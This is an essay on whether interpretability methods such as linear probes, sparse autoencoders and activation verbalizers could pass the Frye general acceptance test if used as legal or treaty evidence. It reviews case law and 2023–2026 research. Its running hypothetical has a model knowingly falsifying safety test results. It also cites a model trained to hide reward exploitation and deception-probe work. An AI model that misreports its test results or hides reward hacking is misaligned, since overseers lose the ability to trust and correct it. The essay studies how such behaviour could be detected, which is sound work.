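# Can AI interpretability methods pass a general acceptance test while the field keeps changing them?

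## The general acceptance test and the methods it would be applied to

Interpretability research examines the inside of an AI model, and not only its outputs, to find out what the model has learned and why it behaves as it does. The general acceptance test is a rule of evidence from American law. Under it, a court hears expert testimony based on a scientific method only if scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Lawyers also call it the Frye test, after the 1923 case in which a court first stated it. The test matters for interpretability when a government or a treaty body wants to use an interpretability result as proof. Suppose states agree on red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that an agreement forbids outright, and inspectors rely on a reading of a model's internals to support a breach finding, a formal decision that a party crossed one of them. The accused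 party's lawyers would ask whether the method meets the standard that courts set for scientific evidence.

The question is hard to answer because interpretability researchers have replaced or downgraded leading methods within a year or two of adopting them. One could answer that no method passes the test yet, that the older and simpler methods already do, or that courts should ask for measured accuracy instead of general acceptance.

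### The ruling in Frye v. United States

James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C., in 1922. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from William Moulton Marston, a Harvard-trained lawyer and psychologist who had examined Frye with a lie detector he had devised himself. Lepore (2015), in *On Evidence*, traces Marston's connection to the case to a course on legal psychology that he taught to practising lawyers at American University. Two of those lawyers became involved in the case. The trial judge refused to admit the test, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. On appeal, his lawyers argued only that the judge was wrong to exclude the test.

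The device measured systolic blood pressure. Van Orsdel (1923), writing for the appeals court in *Frye v. United States*, summarised the theory that changes in a witness's emotions influence blood pressure, and that nervous impulses to the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system produce the rises. An examiner who saw the pressure climb during an answer could then take the rise as a sign of emotion, and the emotion as a sign of deception.

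The court upheld the conviction. It wrote that judges will go a long way in admitting what an expert deduces from a well-recognised principle, but that whatever the expert reasons from must be established firmly enough to have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *2026 Mid-Cycle Report* (2026) reprints that sentence, which is the whole test, and Marston's device failed it. Almost fifty years later, in *United States v. DeBetham* (1972), a defendant in a heroin case offered polygraph results to a federal court in California, and the government still relied on Frye to oppose such evidence.

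The opinion runs to 669 words and never names Marston. It shifted the judge's attention from the expert's credentials, which were good, to the science behind the testimony. But it gives little argument for its rule, and most of the justification comes from later courts, many of them in California.

The general acceptance test exists partly because judges without scientific training are badly placed to decide whether a new technique works, so it leaves that question to people who can. Karnow (2026), a retired California judge, describes his state's version in *Testing the Kelly test* as outsourcing the question of reliability to scientists. Under California's ordinary standard for expert opinion, the judge decides that question and might admit a minority view.

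The other reason concerns juries. In *People v. Law*, a California appeals court worried that the people deciding the facts might believe a new scientific development too readily, overwhelmed by the qualifications and assurances of its developers, who naturally vouch for their own work. The state's Supreme Court similarly said in *People v. Daveggio* (2018), in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, that the rule guards lay jurors against procedures "which seem scientific and infallible, but which actually are not".

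Both worries apply to interpretability. A score from a deception detector looks like a measurement, and hardly any jurors could check it. The worry about developers is even stronger here, because many of the people best able to vouch for an interpretability method work for companies that build AI models. For example, staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the field's main 2025 review of open problems.

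How much acceptance counts as "general" remains unclear. In *People v. Leahy*, a 1994 case about a roadside sobriety test based on involuntary eye movements, the California Supreme Court wrote that the standard does not require unanimity or even majority support. In other decisions, California courts have looked for a clear majority. Karnow, who compares the two standards, adds that no court has explained how to poll a scientific community once it is identified.

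### Daubert, and the states that kept Frye

Federal courts left the Frye test in 1993. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had displaced it. The trial judge now screens the expert's method and may consider several factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, or has done so
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
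- the standards that control how people use the method
- acceptance among the relevant scientists

General acceptance is thus still one factor, but a lack of it no longer decides whether testimony is admitted. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, even if the method is sound. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), it extended the standard to engineers and other non-scientific experts. Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has also required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard, including that the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the facts.

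It is not obvious whether Frye or Daubert is the stricter test. The Supreme Court treated Frye as the more rigid of the two. But by 2012 most commentators thought Daubert was more demanding, according to an article by Eric Helland and Jonathan Klick that the New Jersey Supreme Court Committee on the Rules of Evidence excerpts, though there was very little evidence about the effects of a state's switch to Daubert. The difference could still matter a good deal for a new interpretability method. Low error rates might persuade a federal judge to admit it while the field was still arguing about it, but under Frye that disagreement is itself the ground for exclusion.

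Each American state sets its own rule for admitting expert testimony. The fullest current list is *Admissibility of Expert Testimony in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, last updated in March 2026. The New Jersey committee's survey from the same month agrees that California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington are Frye states. A few other states give general acceptance a special role without strictly requiring it.

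| State | Rule for new scientific methods, 2026 |
|---|---|
| California | Frye, in the form that the state calls the Kelly test |
| Illinois | Frye, written into the state's Rule 702; the party offering the method carries the burden |
| Minnesota | "Frye-Mack": general acceptance, plus proof of proper testing; an advisory committee is considering a move to Daubert |
| New York | Frye, through case law |
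| Pennsylvania | Frye, written into the state's Rule 702 |
| Washington | Frye, through case law |
| Utah | General acceptance is enough for admission, but a party may also prove reliability in other ways |
| Massachusetts | Daubert factors, with general acceptance as the most important |
| Iowa | Courts use both Daubert factors and Frye |

U.S. jurisdictions have been moving away from Frye. The District of Columbia, where the test began, adopted Daubert in 2016. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed Frye in October 2018 but adopted Daubert seven months later, and Maryland adopted Daubert in 2020. Some lists, including the law firm's chart, still show New Jersey as a Frye state, but its high court adopted the Daubert factors for civil cases in 2018 and for criminal cases in 2023. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *2026 Official Court Comment (July 23, 2026) on N.J.R.E. 702* (2026) confirms this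 but declines to adopt the whole body of Daubert case law.

California's variant has separate steps that suit a technical method well. It takes its name from *People v. Kelly*, which Richardson (1976) wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court. Under the Kelly test, whoever offers the evidence must show that the relevant scientists generally accept the new technique as reliable, that the witness who testifies to this acceptance is qualified to do so, and that the analysts followed correct scientific procedures in the case. Once an appellate court approves a technique, that approval applies in later trials unless scientific opinion materially changes, as the court noted in *People v. Venegas*.

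The test does not apply to all expert testimony. In *People v. Stoll* the court held that a defence expert's psychological diagnosis did not need a Kelly showing, although it rested partly on standardised written tests, because it was ordinary expert opinion that jurors could treat with scepticism. An AI specialist who read a model's transcripts and called them evasive might well be allowed to testify on the same basis, but one who reported that a new instrument had detected deception in the model's internals would probably have to meet Kelly.

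### Admission and weight

Admission determines whether the people who decide the facts may consider evidence at all, and weight is how much that evidence counts once they do. According to a summary by Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, a Georgia appeals court ruled in 2022 that a judge may not exclude otherwise sufficient expert testimony merely because the judge finds it unpersuasive, since persuasiveness is for the jury to decide. The distinction is not fixed, however. The committee behind the 2023 federal amendment complained that many judges had treated a weak factual basis, or careless application of the method, as a matter of weight when it should have kept the testimony out.

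The Frye test is a rule for admitting evidence, and international tribunals have no such rule. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, does not exclude scientific evidence for lacking general acceptance. Its judges read the expert reports that the parties file and decide how far to believe them. General acceptance would affect how much weight such a tribunal gives a method. The judges would still consider a method that the field disputes, and the accused state's experts would argue that it should count for little.

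A treaty could change this by barring any finding of breach that rests on a method without general acceptance in the relevant field. A panel would then have to apply the test. Only part of the test's original rationale would support such a clause. International tribunals have no lay jury to protect, but the argument for deferring to experts still applies, because a judge in The Hague has no more training in neural networks than a judge in Washington had in the physiology of blood pressure.

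### What the interpretability methods take in and give out

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the text. These intermediate values are the model's activations. We write the list at one position as a vector h. Every method below works on h or on the parts of the network that produce it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by where the analyst starts. In concept-based methods, the analyst starts with a human idea, such as deception, and searches the network for something that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the analyst starts with the network, takes it apart, and then tries to work out what each part does.

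**Linear probes** are the simplest concept-based method. An analyst collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b that separate the two groups. The probe scores a new activation h as w·h + b, and the analyst flags the case if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The result supports the statistical claim that activations at this layer contain information that correlates with the label. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations and do not identify causal variables.

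**Sparse autoencoders** come from reverse engineering. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns, from many unlabeled activations, to rewrite each activation vector h as a combination of a few components from a long list. The standard form computes component strengths f = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then a reconstruction ĥ = Df + d. Training adjusts W, D, c and d to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which favors accurate reconstructions with few active components. The constant λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Analysts then name each component after looking at the text that activates it. The resulting claim is that a named component was active on a given input, and the name is a hypothesis.

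**Circuits** describe mechanisms. The analyst looks for the subset of a model's components and connections that produces its behaviour on a narrow task. In one well-known result, researchers found that a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Such a finding supports a claim about how a behaviour arises for the kind of input the analysts studied.

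**Ablation and steering** intervene on a direction v of unit length in the space of activations, perhaps one that a probe found. Ablation removes the direction from an activation h, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Steering adds some of it, replacing h with h + αv for a chosen strength α. The analyst then lets the model continue and compares its behaviour with and without the change. Because the analyst changed the activation directly, the result supports a causal claim, provided that the intervention did not just damage the model.

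**Activation verbalizers** are language models that take in another model's activations, often with a question about them, and describe those activations in ordinary sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, includes a version called LatentQA, in which researchers fine-tune a language model for this. A verbalizer's output is by far the easiest for a lawyer to read and probably the hardest to verify, since a language model can write a plausible sentence that the activations do not support. On its own, the output is best treated as a lead to investigate.

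### A treaty case: the falsified safety tests

Several states sign a treaty that bans deploying any model that knowingly falsifies safety test results. A developer in one of those states has its model run part of a safety evaluation, and the model reports that none of the trials produced a dangerous answer, although the logs show that some did. The developer deploys the model anyway. Inspectors obtain a copy of the model, run the recorded text back through it, and apply a deception probe to the activations at the false statement. The probe's score exceeds the threshold, and the inspectors report a breach.

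The logs already prove that the report was false. They cannot prove the word "knowingly", because a model can also misreport by mistake, for instance by losing track of early trials in a long run. The treaty's wording is what forces the inspectors to look inside. To make the finding stand they must show the following:

1. **Identity.** The copy that they examined has the same weights as the deployed model, and the activations belong to the passage in dispute.
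2. **Falsity.** The report was wrong, which the logs establish without any interpretability.
3. **Validity.** The probe separates deliberate falsehood from honest error in models like this one, on test cases with known answers.
4. **Acceptance.** The relevant scientists generally accept the method for this purpose.
5. **Procedure.** A qualified analyst applied the accepted method correctly, with the right layer, threshold, software and reference data.
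6. **Use.** The information that the probe detected contributed to the false report.

In a Frye state, a court would decide whether to admit the probe result based on general acceptance and procedure. An international panel would admit it and weigh everything together.

Validity is hard to establish because a classifier can rely on features that merely accompany what it is meant to detect. Sharkey and colleagues recount that image classifiers have learned to recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A probe is also a classifier, and one trained on examples of fictional characters lying may respond to fiction or tense dialogue rather than lying, and so flag an honest report. Marston's device had the same weakness, since a frightened witness who tells the truth also has raised blood pressure.

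Even a perfectly valid probe shows only that a model holds some information. Showing that the model used it takes different evidence. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found that probes could extract many properties from activations, including sentence length. But the presence of sentence length does not show that the model used it to choose its next word. Barez and colleagues say the field still needs to be careful about what it concludes from the mere presence of information in a network.

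In the treaty case, the inspectors could go further by ablating the direction that the probe had found and having the model rewrite the report from the same logs many times. If the reports became accurate while the model's other work stayed as good as before, the inspectors would have fair evidence that the false statement depended on that information. If the reports stayed false, the model may have contained the information without using it, or the ablation may have missed a second copy elsewhere. Steering would be weaker evidence. If adding the direction to an honest model made it write false reports, that would show that the direction can cause false reports, but not that it caused this one.

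An inspector who has only the probe score can therefore testify that the model's activations carried a pattern associated with deception. Testimony that "the model knew that the report was false and wrote it for that reason" claims more, and under Joiner and the current Rule 702, a federal judge could exclude it and still admit the score.

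## The case that no interpretability method is settled enough

Researchers can use a tool every day without trusting its readings, because it suggests ideas they can check by other means. Nobody in a courtroom can do that checking, so the general acceptance test depends on whether the relevant scientists trust the reading itself for the purpose at hand. By that standard, no interpretability method has been generally accepted, although some have been popular.

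Between 2023 and 2026, interpretability researchers took up one leading way of reading a model's activations, downgraded it, and began to take up another. At no stage did they agree on a test that would show whether a given reading was true, and this makes the turnover a problem. When laboratories replaced mercury thermometers with electronic ones, they could still trust the old temperatures because physicists knew how far a mercury thermometer could be wrong.

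Courts and treaty bodies are also slow. Suppose the inspectors in the case of the falsified safety tests did their work at the end of 2024 and reported that a sparse autoencoder component labelled "deception" was active while the model wrote its false statement. The best-known AI companies had just adopted sparse autoencoders. By the time a panel heard the case in 2026, the accused state's lawyers could quote criticism of the method from several of the people who built it.

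### How sparse autoencoders became the leading method

Sparse autoencoders grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. It holds that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept gets its own direction f in the space of activations. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once. An activation is then a sum h = a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ, where m is much larger than the number of dimensions of h and nearly all of the strengths a are zero. The hypothesis would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were meant to recover the directions.

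Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trace the method's later development in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, published their first results in 2023. They showed that the method worked on small transformers, where they found components that responded to DNA sequences and to legal terminology. Within about a year, researchers had scaled it to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models, for which the company released a public collection of trained autoencoders called Gemma Scope. New designs such as JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK followed quickly, and their inventors usually defended them by showing a better trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active components.

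A judge who polled the field at the end of 2024 would have found what looked like general acceptance of the method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all applied it to their own models, and nearly all the critical papers that Korznikov and colleagues list were published in 2025.

The judge would have found no check against known answers, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. Researchers instead scored their autoencoders on how well they rebuilt activations. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement from late 2025, the company's interpretability team expresses some regret about this period. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it now thinks that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it learned little about whether the method could make activations readable. A lower reconstruction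 error was clearly better, but the team could not say what any particular error implied about what the tool could do.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team of eight, seven of whom had also written the Gemma Scope paper, tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task and wrote up the results as informal research notes. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders really find a model's concepts, the method should help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose to detect harmful intent, which meant identifying prompts in which the user wanted help doing harm, whether or not the model refused.

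The researchers used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data mixed harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They also turned some alarming prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words. They trained on 4,046 examples and held back another 1,014 of the same sort for validation.

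Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution. Most came from other datasets, and they used jailbreaks and innocent rewrites absent from the training set. These examples matter most for legal use, because an inspector applies a method to cases its designers never saw.

The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe, which they call dense because it reads the whole activation, with sparse probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder components. They expected the dense probe to learn accidental patterns in the training data and the sparse ones to generalise better. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

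The opposite happened:

- The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 out of distribution.
- Probes that used a single autoencoder component could not fit even the training set.
- Probes that used about 20 components fitted the training set and did well on similar examples, but got distinctly worse out of distribution.
- Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

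Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. Its out-of-distribution AUROC was 0.048 lower with the original Gemma Scope autoencoders and about 0.04 lower with the fine-tuned ones, so the autoencoders were discarding some of the information the task needed.

It is harder to say why the autoencoders did badly. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. Or the concept may be simple, and these autoencoders learned it poorly or missed some of its directions. The researchers suspect a mixture, and say they found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much any single result should change their minds. They write that this result, from one concept in one model, would not have made them change course by itself. Other groups'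 disappointing results with steering and with attempts to remove knowledge from a model helped persuade them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these parallel studies, has also been peer reviewed. It tested probes under four difficult conditions, using a collection of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. For each task, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary methods, then added autoencoder probes to the options and picked again, so that any improvement would measure what the autoencoders contributed. The autoencoder probes occasionally did better on single datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

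That study shows how a fairer comparison can weaken a promising finding. When the researchers let autoencoder probes pool information from every word of a text, the share of tasks the probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could read the whole text too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the Google DeepMind test, so a court should not treat the two results as fully independent. But both men had helped build the tool, and neither had an obvious reason to want it to fail.

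### Lower priority and refutation

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they say outright that they do not believe the method is useless. They kept it in their toolkit and said that they might return to it if someone made progress on its main flaws. A defender of the method can fairly object that a change of priorities is a judgement about which work will be most productive over the next year, and that a laboratory can stop improving a sound instrument.

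The method did help reveal a flaw in the data for the harmful-intent test. One of the components that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A dense probe might have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing. The researchers removed this and similar clues before running the comparison, which presumably helped the dense probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary methods could also expose such flaws.

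Researchers still use sparse autoencoders and their relatives for that kind of exploration. Google DeepMind considers them powerful for unsupervised discovery, which means finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for. It credits them with revealing that models have internal signals for whether they know facts about a person or place. When researchers can already state their question, the team now prefers to build a dataset and use a simpler method. It published Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection, in the same year as its negative results. In 2026, Anthropic used attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another, to check a newer method. These graphs rely on transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate part of the network instead of only rebuilding its activations.

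At least two leading laboratories still use the method, but the general acceptance test depends on which claims about it are still accepted. Hardly anyone disputes that searching through the components turns up things worth checking. The inspectors' finding rests on a different claim, that when a component labelled "deception" is active, the model is representing deception at that moment. That claim had never been established, and although the 2025 results did not refute it, they made it less likely to hold in general. On this evidence, a sparse autoencoder can give inspectors leads to investigate, but not proof.

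### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

In 2026 doubts about the method extended to the tests that had supported it. Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations, whose true components they knew because they had built them. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of components and the correct number of active ones.

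In the more realistic of the two settings, a few directions appeared often and most were rare. All four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In the easier setting, where every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 out of 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of the components it has learned are wrong. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, but the researchers expect more realistic data to make the task harder.

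They then turned to real language models and asked how well an autoencoder would score if it had learned less. They froze parts of it at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and put these crippled versions through the field's usual tests. The headline scores were close:

| Test | What it measures | Trained autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|---|
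| Reconstruction | Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | How accurately a language model can predict, from a component's label, which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a single component at picking out a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Success at changing one fact in the model while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make random directions look somewhat better than they are. The reconstruction score of 0.79 comes from the version whose directions could move by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score fell to 0.58, and causal editing also got worse. Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders and don't pass judgment on the method itself.

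To compute a component's interpretability score, a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate the component and writes a label for it. A second copy of the model then uses the label to guess which new texts will activate the component, and the score measures how accurate those guesses are. An analyst would use this method to label a component "deception" and defend the label in court. If components that stay close to random directions score almost as high, a high score does little to show that the label names something the model uses.

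In May, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examined six of its evaluations in three ways. He ran each one five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds to see how much the score varied by chance. He scored snapshots of autoencoders taken during training to see whether the scores rose as they should. He also used artificial data with known answers to see whether better autoencoders got better scores.

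Two of the evaluations failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation is meant to reward autoencoders whose components affect one concept without disturbing related ones. At one setting, changing only the random seed made the score vary by 23% of its average value. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well an analyst can remove a misleading association by switching off components. At its standard setting, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin had built from the true answers, below 11 of the 35 he had trained. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

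The other evaluations were more stable, and a probing test based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues did best. But when Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, only 7 of 34 metrics could distinguish them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues had shown three months earlier that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right components, so most of the metrics that distinguished the autoencoders provide little evidence about whether the labels are true.

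Chanin's discrimination tests all used one small model. But his criticism is more useful to the sceptical position than an opponent's would be, because he still calls sparse autoencoders a core tool and believes that better benchmarks are possible. By 2026 the specialists who knew sparse autoencoders best could not agree on how to tell a good one from a slightly worse one. California's rule does not require unanimity, but that helps a method only when most of its field supports it over the objections of a few, and here the objections came from the method's own users.

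### Activation verbalizers and their critics

In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the natural language autoencoder, a new kind of activation verbalizer. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the method uses two adapted copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and writes a short description in English. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation comes close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

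Natural language autoencoders are attractive because nobody has to label components afterwards. In one hard test, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor using a natural language autoencoder traced the behaviour to its cause without the training data, which auditors with earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, had needed.

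The reward, though, does not depend on whether the sentence is true. The reconstruction goal does not require readable English either. The researchers got it by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalising it for drifting from that style. They also acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details. Readers can check claims about the conversation against its text, but a false statement about the model's own processing is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore advises users to read the descriptions for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method. But it announced the tool to the public as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", and a regulator is more likely to read the announcement than the technical paper.

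Šekrst and Geld locate the problem in how the method measures success. A description might say that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right vector. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new wording happened to move the rebuilt vector. A good reconstruction shows that the description picks out the activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does.

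Anthropic's researchers did test more than reconstruction. In one experiment, the model was about to finish a rhyming couplet, and the verbalizer's text mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", ran both texts through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is causal evidence that the word corresponded to something that influenced the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the experiment cannot show whether the state was an intention, a belief or merely a leaning towards a certain word. The treaty in our example bans *knowingly* falsifying test results, so the inspectors' case would depend on that distinction.

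An experiment on one publicly released natural language autoencoder gives some idea of the size of the problem. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether a reader could use a description to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. His reader was the method's own reconstructor, which, unlike a human reader, can compare its answer with the original activation.

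When the false accounts described activations from other conversations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the false accounts differed from the true one in a single claim, the true account won only 60.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 35 trials the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the result is about one and a half standard errors above chance, and the true rate could plausibly be 50% or 70%. The work is a draft by one author and tested one released model. Someone should repeat it at a larger scale before a court relies on it for either side.

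Even so, the test resembles the dispute that the inspectors would face. Suppose a verbalizer describes the activation at the false statement as "the model knows that some trials failed and is reporting that none did". The accused state changes one claim, answering that the model has lost track of the early trials and is reporting that none failed. Denamganaï chose false claims that anyone could check against the conversation, which he regards as the easiest case. He did not test claims such as whether the model knew, which no transcript can settle.

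These criticisms appeared in October 2026, the same year as the method. Sparse autoencoders went from their first success to Google DeepMind's negative results in about two years. If inspectors had used the newest tool both times, serious doubts about their evidence would have been published well before most international cases end.

### Standards that the field is still writing

All this may be ordinary scientific progress, and researchers' quickness to criticise their own tools is a good reason to trust them. But a court has to trust a particular reading, and for that it would help to know what the field expects a trustworthy reading to look like.

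Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set out three expectations in May 2026. A claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, so that some test could in principle prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding up across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It should also be predictive, meaning that it says in advance what the model will do under new conditions. They want developers to evaluate models by their mechanisms as well as their outputs, but their proposal begins "If we trusted interpretability". They rated four families of methods:

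| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, built to pass their decisions through concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each part of its input | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. Lee and colleagues attribute the low mark for sparse autoencoders partly to the autoencoders' dependence on training data. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to find a component for refusing requests, but it failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

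They also show that an interpretation can fit every available example and still be wrong. For example, a neuron might control whether a translation model refers to a doctor as a man, in a dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would mean the model is biased, or it might respond to men, which would mean there is no bias. No example in that dataset can show which reading is right. An analyst needs cases where the two readings predict different behavior. Likewise, a component labelled "deception" needs to be tested on honest mistakes.

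The table is limited evidence because it comes from the conclusion of a paper that argues for a position, and its marks are the judgements of seven people, made without a scoring procedure. It also leaves out circuits, ablation and activation verbalizers. The three standards may be stricter than a court's. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to work as a science of models, but a technique could be reliable enough for the Kelly test in one narrow use without predicting much.

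A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues also describes the scope and standards of interpretability as still evolving, and cites the paper by Lee and colleagues among the calls for stricter standards. Fazl Barez, who led the survey, is one of that paper's seven authors, so the two are not independent evidence. But he had more than twenty co-authors on the survey, from universities and AI organisations in several countries. The survey also proposes its own framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms, with five dimensions and a protocol for combining them, which would be unnecessary if the field already had an agreed way of checking such claims.

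Barez and colleagues also sort current work into six research programmes:

- a pragmatic one that measures itself on practical safety tasks
- an ambitious one that aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms
- one that studies how abilities develop during training
- one that traces the causes of behaviour over time
- one that asks models to interpret themselves
- one that hands the analysis over to automated systems

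Google DeepMind's team has moved from the ambitious programme to the pragmatic one because the complete account still seemed far out of reach. The team no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that only study its behaviour. It now thinks that both can mislead, and that rigour comes mostly from trying to disprove one's own hypothesis. It also says that most existing interpretability techniques don't work well on large models that act over many steps, a description that fits the model in our treaty case fairly well.

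Sceptics can make too much of the six programmes. Scientists with different aims often accept the same instrument, as biologists and chemists both accept a pH meter. Rival programmes would prevent general acceptance only if their members disagreed about what a reading proves. They do disagree about whether a sparse autoencoder's label or a verbalizer's sentence describes what a model is doing. It is much less clear that they disagree about linear probes, which are used to make a smaller claim. Probes also outperformed sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's own test and were the only method that Lee and colleagues rated "yes" for reproducibility.

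## The case that the older, simpler methods already qualify

Researchers lowered their opinion of sparse autoencoders largely because a linear probe or some other ordinary method had done the same job better. A defender of the older methods can therefore argue that the turnover of the last few years counts in their favor, because the field tried a more ambitious tool, found that it performed worse than one it already had, and went back.

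On this view, sceptics should judge how much the field has changed by what analysts do with their tools, rather than by counting the tools' names. Analysts have kept probing activations and intervening on them throughout. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probing to a series of papers that began in 2015, and still rank probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what a network represents. Giulianelli and colleagues showed in 2018 that a trained probe could also steer a language model.

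The argument depends on distinguishing a method's principle from its implementation. The principle is the claim about the world that the method depends on. For a linear probe, the principle is that a weighted sum of activations can detect some properties, and that weights fitted on labelled examples will work on new examples of the same kind. The implementation is everything the analyst chooses, such as the layer, the training examples and the threshold. If scientists accept the principle, they can improve the implementation every year without reopening the question of acceptance. Courts may draw the line elsewhere, but the distinction is reasonable, and it gives the defender a claim that we can check.

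### How an analyst builds and tests a probe

A well-known recipe for a deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who published it in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, followed it on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B:

1. They took about 200 short factual statements and paired each with two instructions. One told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers inserted the same statement as the model's reply in both versions, so the model did not write anything.
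2. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations at layer 20, leaving out the last five tokens (words or word fragments) of the reply. A fragment such as "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe had to learn from whatever the instruction had changed.
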